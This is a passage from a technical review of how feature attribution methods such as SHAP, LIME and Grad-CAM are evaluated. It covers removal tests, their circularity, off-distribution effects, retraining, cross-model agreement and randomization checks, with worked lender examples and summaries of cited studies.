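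The planted shortcuts were also strong by design. In both studies by Adebayo and colleagues, the shortcut was usually enough to determine the network's answer. A deployed network may combine a weak shortcut with substantial legitimate evidence, as the COVID-19 classifiers may have done. Success on a strong shortcut doesn't show that a map would reveal a weak one.

Zhang and colleagues present their test as a way to rule methods out, because a single network on which a method fails refutes the claim that it works for every network of that type. A pass applies only to the network and settings tested. A failure doesn't establish the method's error rate on trained models.

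## Removal tests and why SHAP can score well on them by construction

Few models have a planted shortcut or hand-set weights, so researchers more often judge attributions with removal tests, which work on any model. A removal test deletes or replaces the features an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the attribution has found the features that matter, the output should change quickly.

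### How to compute the scores

Most removal tests use one of these scores.

- Deletion: start from the whole input, remove the features one at a time from the highest-ranked down, and average the outputs along the way. A lower average is better.
- Insertion: start with every feature removed, restore them in the same order, and average the outputs. A higher average is better.
- Comprehensiveness: the output for the whole input minus the output after removing the top k features. Higher is better.
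- Sufficiency: the output for the whole input minus the output when only the top k features remain. Lower is better, despite the name.

The lender gives 10 points for having savings, a guarantor or both, and 4 for a steady job. For an applicant with all three, as before, SHAP ranks the job last, while removing one feature at a time ranks it first. The table follows both rankings, with savings before the guarantor where they tie.

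| Features removed or restored | Deletion, SHAP order | Deletion, single-removal order | Insertion, SHAP order | Insertion, single-removal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Average | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 |

Which order scores better depends on k. Comprehensiveness is 0 for SHAP's order and 4 for the other at k = 1, and 10 and 4 at k = 2. Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 4 for SHAP's order and 10 for the other at k = 1, and 4 and 0 at k = 2. Researchers usually average over several values of k, and averaging over these two puts SHAP's order slightly ahead on both measures.

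No ranking of these three features is best on every test. The order savings, job, guarantor has the highest average on both insertion and deletion, 9.5, which makes it the best on insertion and the worst on deletion. Trained networks produce similar conflicts. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, compared eleven published attribution methods on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. For the network ResNet50, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.065) and the worst insertion score (0.154).

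### The circularity

Every output in the table is a coalition value. The deletion columns give v for the features that remain, and the insertion columns give v for the features restored so far. SHAP averages differences between these same values. If the test removes features the way SHAP's value function does, the attribution is therefore evaluated with the same values used to compute it.

KernelSHAP fits its attributions to the coalition values, and the removal test then checks a few of the same values. In an additive model the fit is perfect, and no ranking can beat SHAP's on deletion or insertion. This is why marginal SHAP was certain to score best in the experiment on LendingClub loans. A good score shows that the attribution fairly summarizes what removal does to the output, which isn't trivial when features interact. It doesn't show whether removal reveals how the model handled the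 original input.

Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) acknowledge this about their own result in *FairFRESH*. Their system recommends food to households that share a pantry. The players are five components of the system (taste, pantry contents, retrieved dietary evidence, popularity and a fairness rule) instead of input features. For each coalition, they switch off the other components, rerun the system and record how useful the system predicts a recommended food will be to its recipient, or zero if that person no longer receives it.

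Sathvik and colleagues then compared each component's attribution with the utility lost when they switched off that component alone, using 500 households assembled from survey respondents. The correlation was 0.763 for Shapley values and 0.597 for the Banzhaf index, which averages the same marginal contributions but gives every coalition equal weight. They point out that the test switches components off exactly as the value function does. In their view, the result shows agreement with the system's own removal behaviour, "not causal faithfulness in a stronger sense".

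We can estimate how much of the correlation comes from the formulas alone. With five players, each component has 16 marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other four. One of these is the removal loss, the loss from switching the component off while the other four stay on. The Shapley value gives it a weight of 1/5, and the Banzhaf index gives it 1/16. If the 16 contributions were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the removal loss would still have a correlation of 0.61 with the Shapley value and 0.25 with the Banzhaf index. Real contributions are related to each other, so we can't simply subtract 0.61 from 0.763, but we shouldn't compare 0.763 with zero either. The Shapley value's lead over the Banzhaf index is in the direction we would expect from the weights.

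The same study contains a less circular check. The pantry component had the largest Shapley value, 0.246 out of a total of 0.616. In a separate experiment, Sathvik and colleagues replaced each person's record of the previous day's food with a random set of the same size, instead of setting the pantry signal to zero. The share of the foods people went on to eat that appeared in the system's top 20 fell from 0.293 to 0.045. This is better evidence that the pantry component matters, because both the replacement and the outcome differ from those in the value function, but it covers only one of the five components.

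### Training an explainer on the tests

One can also optimise for removal scores directly. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten removal metrics, including deletion and insertion, in a common notation. They assume that there is an attribution whose sums track removal effects better than any other's, whichever sets of features are removed. They prove that this attribution would have the best possible score on all ten metrics, and propose it as a substitute for the missing ground truth. They train a network to approximate it, and report that the network had the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks. But they train the network to maximise the correlation between its attributions and removal effects, and use the ten metrics to select its training examples, so it should score well on those metrics.

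Their theorem also assumes that some attribution is right about every removal, and none exists for the lender with the guarantor. Removing the job lowers the score by 4 points and removing the guarantor doesn't change it, so the job must get the larger attribution. But removing the savings and the guarantor lowers the score by 10, while removing the savings and the job lowers it by 4, so the guarantor must get the larger attribution, which contradicts the first requirement. An attribution that is right about every removal can exist only if the model's features don't substitute for each other in this way, and SHAP is least disputed for such models.

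### An audit of small decision models

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran removal tests on language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The main comparison used 100 inputs and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model's two tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to rate the urgency of invented emergency-department notes. The features were words, and removal meant deleting them. KernelSHAP used up to 512 coalitions per input.

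The emergency notes also have a partial answer key, because the program that generated them inserted one or two sentences with the clinical signs that determine the correct rating. For notes the model rated correctly, the last column gives the share of top-ranked words that fall in those sentences.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Deletion | Insertion | Top words in planted sentences |
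|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0.433 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.808 | 55.1% |
| LIME | 0.464 | −0.022 | 0.152 | 0.830 | 50.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | −0.065 | 0.122 | 0.840 | 48.3% |
| Random order | 0.056 | 0.393 | 0.561 | 0.502 | 32.5% |

KernelSHAP is best on three of the four removal scores and, excluding the random order, single removal is worst on all four. On the planted sentences the ranking is reversed. KernelSHAP's lead over single removal is roughly what we would expect from the circularity, because KernelSHAP deletes many words together when it computes the attribution, as the test does, while single removal deletes only one. LIME also deletes words in groups and also beats single removal.

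The planted sentences are also an imperfect answer key, because they determine the correct rating but the model may have used other words. In one note, KernelSHAP gave "emergency", which appears in the opening sentence about the patient's arrival, almost as much credit as "seizing". If the model does respond to that word, KernelSHAP's score in the last column falls even though the attribution is correct. Delaunay suggests another reason, that Shapley methods spread credit over all the words that occur together. The results are less clear-cut for the other task, on sentence pairs, where single removal had the best insertion scores, 0.790 against 0.774 for KernelSHAP on the three-way question and 0.854 against 0.842 on the yes-or-no version.

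In a further experiment, the right answers are more certain because they come from a stated rule rather than a removal score. Delaunay instructed four models to rate a routine note as urgent if it contained a code word such as "velvet", and kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. When either of two code words was enough, single removal ranked 71.4 per cent of the code words at the top, LIME 89.3 per cent and KernelSHAP all of them. With three interchangeable code words, the figures were 64.3, 57.1 and 100 per cent. When the rule required both words, single removal and KernelSHAP found them every time. These cases repeat the savings and guarantor examples in trained models, and KernelSHAP's success is real evidence in its favour. However, the rules were as strong as the planted shortcuts in the image experiments, so a weak influence might be harder to find.

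### Probability or log-odds

The removal score also depends on whether the test measures the output in log-odds or probabilities. In Delaunay's illustration, a note contains two clinical signs, each almost enough for an urgent rating. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so a test that uses probabilities shows little effect.

Delaunay therefore also ran KernelSHAP on log-odds, reusing the same model outputs. Across four models, this version scored significantly higher on comprehensiveness measured in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but the two versions did not differ significantly on comprehensiveness measured in probabilities (p = 0.606). The version that fits log-odds did better when the test measured log-odds, so the choice of output introduces the same circularity. This advantage did not appear on the smallest model, where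 the log-odds version won on two of the four questions (two per task) and lost on the other two.

The scale mattered more for interactions. For the rule with three interchangeable code words, interaction values computed from log-odds identified the words as substitutes in 89.3 per cent of cases, compared with 57.1 per cent for values computed from probabilities. For the rule that required both code words, probabilities did slightly better, at 100 per cent compared with 92 per cent for log-odds.

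### When removal does its own damage

Removal tests also feed the model off-distribution inputs. When a black square covers part of a photograph, the model's output may fall because the covered content is missing or because the square is there.

Suppose a classifier adds 10 points to its bird score when a photograph has a bird in the centre. It also subtracts 6 points for a black corner, which it has learned from night photographs to associate with bats. A photograph of a bird with plain sky in the corner scores 10. With a black baseline, the coalition values are −6 for neither region, 4 for the bird alone, 0 for the corner alone and 10 for both, so the Shapley values are 10 for the bird and 6 for the corner. A removal test that paints the corner black lowers the score from 10 to 4, a drop of 6. This matches the corner's Shapley value, but only because both calculations replace the sky with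 black. Painting the corner grey would have left the score at 10, showing that the 6 points came from the black paint rather than the sky.

Delaunay's audit contains a sign of this kind of damage. In the three-way sentence task, deleting words in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.195, while replacing them with "[MASK]" in random order gave 0.297. The random order was no better informed in the second case, so the placeholder itself seems to have disturbed the model. Switching from deletion to "[MASK]" also lowered KernelSHAP's score from 0.658 to 0.584, so its lead over random order shrank from 0.463 to 0.287.

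A sufficiency score can raise the same doubt. KernelSHAP's sufficiency score was negative on the emergency notes, so the model assigned a higher probability when given only the top words than when given the whole note. Delaunay interprets this as evidence that the neutral sentences dilute the model's certainty. That may be right, but a handful of disconnected words is an unusual input, which could also have raised the probability. The score can't distinguish between these explanations.

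### Retraining and realistic replacement

Hooker and colleagues (2019) dealt with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. They removed the top-ranked features from the images, trained a new model on the altered images, and measured the drop in accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with blanked patches, unfamiliar inputs can't explain the drop. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

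Retraining takes extra computing time, and it tests a different model. Suppose the original model relies on savings and ignores the guarantor, although in the data every applicant with one has the other. A model retrained without savings would switch to the guarantor and lose no accuracy, so an attribution that had correctly credited savings would get a lower score. Retraining measures whether the data contain a substitute for the removed features, which is useful for choosing what to collect but doesn't show what the original model used. The blanked patches can also carry information, because if an attribution outlines the bird closely, the shape of the hole still shows that there was a bird.

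Realistic replacement keeps the original model and fills the gap with plausible values, such as estimates from the surrounding pixels. A good enough fill may restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove, which is similar to the difficulty with conditional SHAP.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters, using a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They tested seven attribution methods, none of them SHAP, on 116 scans. The model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them through a step called attention. This allows a cleaner form of removal called attention masking, which excludes a patch from the computation without replacing it. The table gives deletion scores for two of the methods and a random order.

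| Replacement | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.409 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.476 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.512 |

HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks useless with black patches but clearly better than chance with attention masking. The black and white values lay far outside the range of the real scans, and black patches probably disrupted the classifier so badly that the order of removal hardly mattered. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the order of the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, changed with the replacement method. That finding is weaker because their confidence intervals overlap in every row. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57 per cent.

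The ranking of methods also depended on which class the maps explained. A Grad-CAM map explains the score of one class, whereas a map of raw attention is the same for all classes. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Attention Rollout, which uses only attention, scored 0.413. Grad-CAM therefore beats Attention Rollout only when its map targets the class under test. SHAP explains one chosen output, so it would have the same advantage over attention maps.

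The size of the removed pieces could also affect the results. Poolpol and colleagues list piece size as a known sensitivity of these tests, along with the choice between the predicted class and the true one, but they tested neither. On text, Delaunay compared whole words with the word fragments that the model processes, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency changed by no more than 0.03.

### Training the model on masked inputs

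A developer can also prepare the model for removal before anyone tests it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a model that their company, Guide Labs, built this way. They require a faithful attribution to have agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effects of a given family of interventions to within a set tolerance. Validity means that the interventions produce only the kinds of inputs the model was trained on. SHAP's common reference values for text (zero vectors, random words and arbitrary masks) fail the validity requirement in an ordinary language model, because the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike its training data.

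Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which a mask token hides some of the words, so inputs with hidden words resemble its training data. In the general recipe, each training example has a hiding rate t between 0 and 1, and each word is hidden with probability t. If the developer draws t uniformly, then for any word i, the chance that exactly the words in S remain visible among the other d − 1 words is |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!. This is the Shapley formula's weight for the coalition S, so the model would train on coalitions in the same proportions in which SHAP averages over them.

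Making masked inputs valid doesn't guarantee that attributions will agree. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the change in the output when that word alone is masked. For the lender with the guarantor, this gives 0 for both the savings and the guarantor, even though hiding both together lowers the score by 10 points. Training the lender's model on incomplete applications wouldn't change this. A model trained on masked inputs also learns to infer a hidden word from its neighbours, so hiding one word may have little effect on the output even if the model uses that word whenever it is visible. Developers also have to choose this approach during training, so someone who receives a finished model without it must retrain the model or accept off-distribution inputs.

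### A high score by another route

Even a removal test with familiar inputs records only outputs, so a map can score highly without reflecting the model's computation. Zhang and McMillan show this with an optimiser that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion score. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it reached 0.849, while the best of the eleven published methods reached 0.566.

For each photograph, they then switched off channels in the network's last convolutional block, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced the predicted class's probability, until that probability fell below half. The original prediction depended on these channels. They repeated the insertion test with the channels off. Grad-CAM and seven other published methods kept between 36 and 46 per cent of their insertion scores across two networks, while the optimised maps kept 79 per cent on one network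 and 82 per cent on the other. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference to any method.

So the optimiser had found partial images that produced the right class mostly without the channels behind the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. In another test they gave the optimiser an all-black image and a target class, and for 97.1 per cent of the classes it found a pattern that made ResNet50 return the target. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have created the pattern by altering pixels.

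Zhang and McMillan got better maps when they blocked any search step that would push the network's internal activations further from their values on the original photograph. Under the strictest version of this constraint, the insertion score for ResNet50 fell to 0.590, the share that survived the channel test to 42 per cent, and the success rate on black images to 0.1 per cent. Nearly all of the optimiser's lead over the published methods had come from rerouting.

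They acknowledge that their channel test has limits. Setting channels to zero creates unnatural states inside the network, and no threshold marks where rerouting begins. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that masks patches didn't separate the optimised maps from those of two published methods. On the VGG16 network, one variant of their filter passed the channel test but still produced the requested class from 95.2 per cent of black images, so neither check is enough alone.

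Zhang and McMillan did not test SHAP. SHAP doesn't search for inputs that raise its insertion score, so nothing suggests that it reroutes to the same extent. An explainer trained on removal metrics, like that of Guo and colleagues, is more at risk of this. SHAP still shares the underlying weakness, because its coalition values come from partial images, which the network may not process as it did the whole photograph. A method that does very well on insertion and badly on deletion, or the reverse, deserves suspicion, and checking for this doesn't require looking inside the network. For ResNet50, the optimised maps had the highest insertion score but also the worst deletion score, 0.207.

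### Which claims a good removal score supports

Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the features. Attributions of 20, 1 and 0 get the same score as 7, 6 and 5 if the features are in the same order. So none of the four tests can support the claim about the sum of the attributions.

A good score gives some support to the dependence claim. If removing the top five words sharply lowers the probability, the output depends on something in that group, at least when the words are replaced in that particular way. The group may still include words that have no effect. The score also doesn't rule out dependence on other features, since a low-ranked feature can be a substitute that matters only once the others are removed. Support is stronger when the test replaces features differently from SHAP's value function, because the two are then less likely to share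 an error such as the black corner.

A removal test supports the change claim only for the removals it carried out. With 20 features, a deletion curve covers 21 of the 1,048,576 possible coalitions. For those 21, the user can read the effect of removal from the curve and doesn't need the attribution. The curve doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed slightly, such as a small increase in income, or took another realistic value.

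A removal score is no evidence for the mechanism claim, because the two programs for the first lender's score have identical deletion and insertion curves as well as identical Shapley values. Zhang and McMillan had to switch off parts of the network to find out that the optimised maps relied on a different computation.

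## Experiments on whether different models produce the same maps, and what agreement shows

Removal tests examine one model at a time, but researchers also train several models for the same task and compare their attributions for the same input. Some treat agreement as a reason to trust the maps. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, for example, trained networks 20 times on different random samples of brain scans and checked whether the saliency maps picked out the same regions. Agreement would show that the map doesn't depend on one particular training run, but it is less clear that it makes the map more likely to be faithful.

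### Copies of one architecture

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Seed variation is the difference between copies of a model that are trained identically except for these choices. Two papers from 2021 gave early measurements of its effect on attributions.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained the same models repeatedly while changing the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for edema (fluid build-up). They computed SHAP values for the same test images on every copy, and Integrated Gradients on some of them.

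To compare two copies, they trained a logistic regression to tell which copy an attribution came from. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the pair is

C = 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|.

A classifier that is right half the time gives a consistency of 1, and one that is always right gives 0. The table shows the average consistency of the SHAP values.

| Model | Images | Accuracy on the task | SHAP consistency |
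|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |

The paper's headline figure of about 33 per cent is for the X-ray network, where the classifier identified the right copy about 83 per cent of the time. Single networks trained on digits scored between 0 and 0.07. Integrated Gradients scored lower than SHAP, at 0.17 on the X-rays and 0 on the digits.

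Consistency can be low even when the maps look the same, because it depends on how easily a classifier can separate them, not on how far apart they are. Suppose two copies receive identical attributions, except that a corner pixel always gets 0.001 in one and 0.002 in the other. A classifier could separate them every time, so C would be 0, although nobody could see the difference. Consistency can also be high when the copies disagree, because the classifier never compares the two maps of one image. If the second copy's map for each image were the first copy's map for the next image in the list, the two collections would be the same and C would be 1, even though the copies disagreed about every image.

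The digit networks do seem to differ internally. Watson and colleagues compared their layers and found that the final layers were similar across seeds, while the convolutional layers were very different. They conclude that the explanations differ because the models do, which, as they acknowledge, follows only if the explanations are faithful. The support vector machine's score fits their account, since its training problem has a single best solution, so different seeds lead to almost the same model. But an unfaithful method would also produce nearly identical maps for two nearly identical models. Pretraining may also have affected the X-ray network's score, because every copy began from pretrained weights.

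The other early paper, *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* by Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), proves that a classifier's labels place almost no limit on its gradients. For any two-label classifier and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, Black and colleagues construct a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first. The second classifier has the gradients of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

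The construction shifts g up or down until it has the right sign. For example, suppose a model accepts an applicant when h(x) = x is positive, and let g(x) = sin(10x). The new score is sin(10x) + 2 for positive x and sin(10x) − 2 for negative x, with a steep ramp joining the two at zero. This score is positive exactly when x is positive, so both models accept the same applicants. The slope of h is always 1, while the slope of the new score varies between −10 and 10 outside the ramp.

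The theorem concerns labels rather than scores, and it doesn't carry over to SHAP. Suppose two models' outputs differ by at most δ on every input that SHAP evaluates. Each coalition value then differs by at most δ, and each marginal contribution by at most 2δ. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it differs by at most 2δ. If two models' exact SHAP values for a feature differ by 5 points, their outputs must therefore differ by at least 2.5 points on some input that SHAP used. This is a real difference in behaviour, although with marginal SHAP it may occur only on off-distribution inputs. Gradients have no such limit, because two models with nearly equal outputs can have very different slopes.

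Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks per dataset and compared gradients between copies with different seeds. As a baseline, they also compared gradients for unrelated inputs on the same network. The table gives rank correlations for the tabular datasets and structural similarity for the two image datasets.

| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
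| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Seizure | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Adult | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.18 | 0.82 |

On the seizure data, two networks' gradients for the same patient were hardly more alike than one network's gradients for two different patients. On the clothing images, one network's maps of different garments resembled each other more than two networks' maps of the same garment. The maps from the Adult and tissue networks agreed well, so changing the seed doesn't always cause large disagreement. Part of the disagreement on German Credit reflects different predictions, since at least one pair of networks gave conflicting labels to 57 per cent of the test applicants.

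Black and colleagues found that averaging the attributions of several networks made them agree more. Some increase is expected because averaging reduces independent noise. Suppose that a quarter of the variance in each map comes from a pattern common to all copies, and the rest is independent noise. Two single maps then have a correlation of 0.25, while two averages of 15 maps each have a correlation of 0.83. The averages can be a good explanation of an ensemble that averages the networks' outputs, but averaging does not make the maps more informative about any one network.

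### Six architectures with ten copies each

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared maps within and across architectures to find out whether a network that predicts people's judgements can reveal which parts of an image people rely on. They used AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity and quality. They excluded images made from prompts for art, illustrations and other unrealistic content, which left 1,367.

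The researchers froze the weights of six pretrained image networks and trained a small extra network, or head, to turn each network's features into an authenticity rating. They trained ten heads for each network, using different random starts and different splits of the data. Before computing Grad-CAM maps, they removed channels from the last convolutional layer as long as this reduced the error on the test images.

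The table's first column of numbers gives the correlation between predicted and human authenticity ratings, and the second gives that correlation after controlling for the image's rated quality. The last three columns compare the maps of the ten copies. "Top 5% overlap" takes the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels in each of two Grad-CAM maps and divides the area they share by the total area they cover together.

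| Network | Authenticity | Allowing for quality | Grad-CAM correlation | Top 5% overlap | LIME correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

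The Grad-CAM correlations within an architecture are high, from 0.78 to 0.99, but the frozen weights explain much of this. All ten copies have the same activation maps, so only the weights that Grad-CAM gives those maps can differ. Suppose one channel's activations over four patches of an image are (9, 1, 0, 0) and another's are (7, 3, 0, 0). If one head uses only the first channel and another head uses only the second, their Grad-CAM maps still have a correlation of 0.95. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that they measured the consistency of the heads, not of the whole architecture across training runs.

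Agreement was much weaker across architectures. Correlations between Grad-CAM maps were low to moderate on average, and those between LIME maps were mostly low. The third method, which masks small squares around each pixel and records the change in the rating, gave correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

For Grad-CAM and LIME, the researchers averaged each architecture's ten maps before comparing architectures. This removes most of the random differences between heads, so those differences can't explain the weak agreement. The masking result is less certain. Masking one image for all 60 copies takes about two hours, so the researchers used one copy per architecture and did not measure how well masking maps agree within an architecture. Noise in the maps may explain some of the near-zero correlation.

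The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable, yet their predictions contained almost no information about authenticity beyond what the quality ratings already supplied. Quality and authenticity ratings had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality. The maps may be perfectly faithful to such a network, but they can't support a claim about how people recognise authentic images. ResNet152 also had very stable maps, and it had the largest prediction error of the six networks. Within each architecture, images with more consistent maps did not have significantly smaller errors.

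The architectures may well have used different cues. Averaging the predictions of all 60 copies raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, from at most 0.64 for the average copy of any single architecture. We would expect this gain if the networks relied on different cues, but it doesn't prove that they did, because averaging also reduces noise.

Re Depaolini and Hasson did not test SHAP. The closest method they tested was LIME, which also hides regions of the image and records the output. Its linear fit accounted for only about 44 to 60 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. The result gives a reason to expect that KernelSHAP maps would also differ between architectures, but it does not show by how much.

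### The assumption that equal predictions mean equal reasoning

Agreement would be strong evidence of faithfulness if models with the same predictions always reasoned the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume this, and they state the assumption as follows: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. They add that, in theory, one could call an explanation faithful if every model that mimicked the original model's decisions received the same explanation. They report the assumption without defending it and leave its merits for others to discuss.

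The assumption is false in general, as the two programs for the lender's score show. The copied feature is a clearer case for attributions. The models f = x1 and f = x2 make identical predictions on all real data, but marginal SHAP attributes those predictions to a different input in each model. Under the assumption, we would have to call marginal SHAP unfaithful for showing a real difference. Conditional SHAP passes the test because its attributions for the two models are identical, even though the models have no input in common.

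Researchers often change a few words in a sentence, find that the predicted label stays the same but the attribution changes, and conclude that the attribution method is unreliable. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model's reasoning may have changed too. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, since even random reasoning would give the same label half the time when there are only two. The same objection applies when two models give one input the same label.

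Ju and colleagues also show that removal tests are circular. They could make any of three attribution methods for text score best by altering the words the way that method does. Agreement between models has a similar weakness as evidence, because it compares one attribution with another and neither is known to be correct.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside. Under its principle of model relativism, an explanation should depend on the model it explains. If two models reach similar predictions through different mechanisms, their explanations should differ, and a good test should reward this. For example, someone choosing between two equally accurate credit models would want to know that only one of them uses gender.

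Rawal and colleagues also hold that explanations should not depend on how a model behaves off-distribution. Their test, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how well one can predict the model's output from real examples with similar values of those features. They tried it on ten models that decide by race or gender on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME creates, which is meant to make these methods name a harmless feature as the most important. For all ten models, AXE scored explanations that named the true feature above those that named the harmless one. Two scores based on perturbing the inputs did so in only half of their tests.

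The two principles conflict when features carry the same information. The models f = x1 and f = x2 have different mechanisms, so model relativism requires different explanations. But they behave identically on all real data, so the other principle requires the same explanation. AXE can't distinguish the two models, because either feature perfectly predicts the output of either model.

### Why unfaithful maps can agree

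Maps from different models can agree for several reasons even when they do not reflect what the models do. Unfaithful maps are therefore harder to detect than random maps, which rarely agree.

The image itself can make two maps agree, because a pixel whose value equals its baseline gets a single-baseline SHAP value of zero in every model. Suppose an image has two white pixels (value 1) and eight black pixels (value 0), and the baseline is black. One linear model has weights of 2 and 1 on the white pixels, and another has weights of 1 and 2. Each white pixel's attribution equals its weight, and every black pixel's attribution is zero. The correlation between the two maps is 0.76, although the models rank the white pixels in opposite orders. Both maps are faithful, but most of their agreement comes from the black background.

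A method can also produce agreement by drawing coarse or smooth maps. If two maps each highlight a random 10 per cent of an image, they share about 5 per cent of their combined area. If each highlights 70 per cent, they share about 54 per cent. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* shows how much coarseness can vary. It compares maps from three networks with areas that human annotators marked on CT scans of possible drowning victims. One network's maps covered the marked areas completely, but only 14 per cent of the highlighted region lay inside them, so the maps highlighted about seven times the area that the annotators had marked. Such a map will overlap with almost any other map of the same scan.

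Shared pretraining is another cause of agreement. Networks that start from the same weights respond to the same patterns before they learn the new task. Their maps may show those patterns whether or not the finished networks use them, as the frozen networks with different heads illustrate.

Models that learn the same shortcut can produce maps that agree. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, and then replaced the questions with blank text. The model kept its original answer for 64.0 per cent of the examples. If several models learned to answer without reading the question, faithful attributions for all of them would assign it little importance. The maps would agree and be correct about the models, but their agreement would not show that the models understood the task. The same applies to the letters in the COVID-19 X-rays, which could help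 any network trained on those sources predict the label.

### How much agreement should raise confidence

The strength of agreement as evidence of faithfulness depends on how often maps agree when they are faithful, compared with when they are not. Suppose a user thinks a method's maps are equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful for two models, and that the two models' maps agree 80 per cent of the time if they are faithful and 60 per cent if they are not. In 200 such cases, 100 pairs of maps would be faithful and 80 of those would agree, while 60 of the 100 unfaithful pairs would also agree. So 80 of the 140 pairs that agree, or 57 per cent, would be faithful.

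| Faithful maps agree | Unfaithful maps agree | Probability of faithfulness, given agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% |

If unfaithful maps agree only 10 per cent of the time, the same observation raises the probability to 89 per cent. The last row covers models that usually use different parts of the image. Faithful maps of these models would usually differ, so agreement makes it less likely that the maps are faithful. For example, a user who compares a convolutional network with a transformer needs some reason to think that both use the same parts of the image before assuming that agreement is evidence that the maps are faithful.

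Adding more models helps little if the cases of agreement are not independent. With the figures in the first row, each independent case multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 80/60, so ten cases would raise the probability from 50 to 95 per cent. But if the maps agree because the method outlines the main object in any photograph, it will do so for every model, and ten cases will provide little more evidence than one.

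### Randomization checks

One way to estimate how much unfaithful maps would agree is to compare a trained network's map with the map of a network that has learned nothing about the task. Any agreement between the two must come from the image, the method or the architecture.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this comparison as a test of attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time. In the data test, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels. They measured how similar the resulting maps were to the originals using rank correlation, structural similarity and a comparison of edge directions. A map that barely changes when the weights change can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

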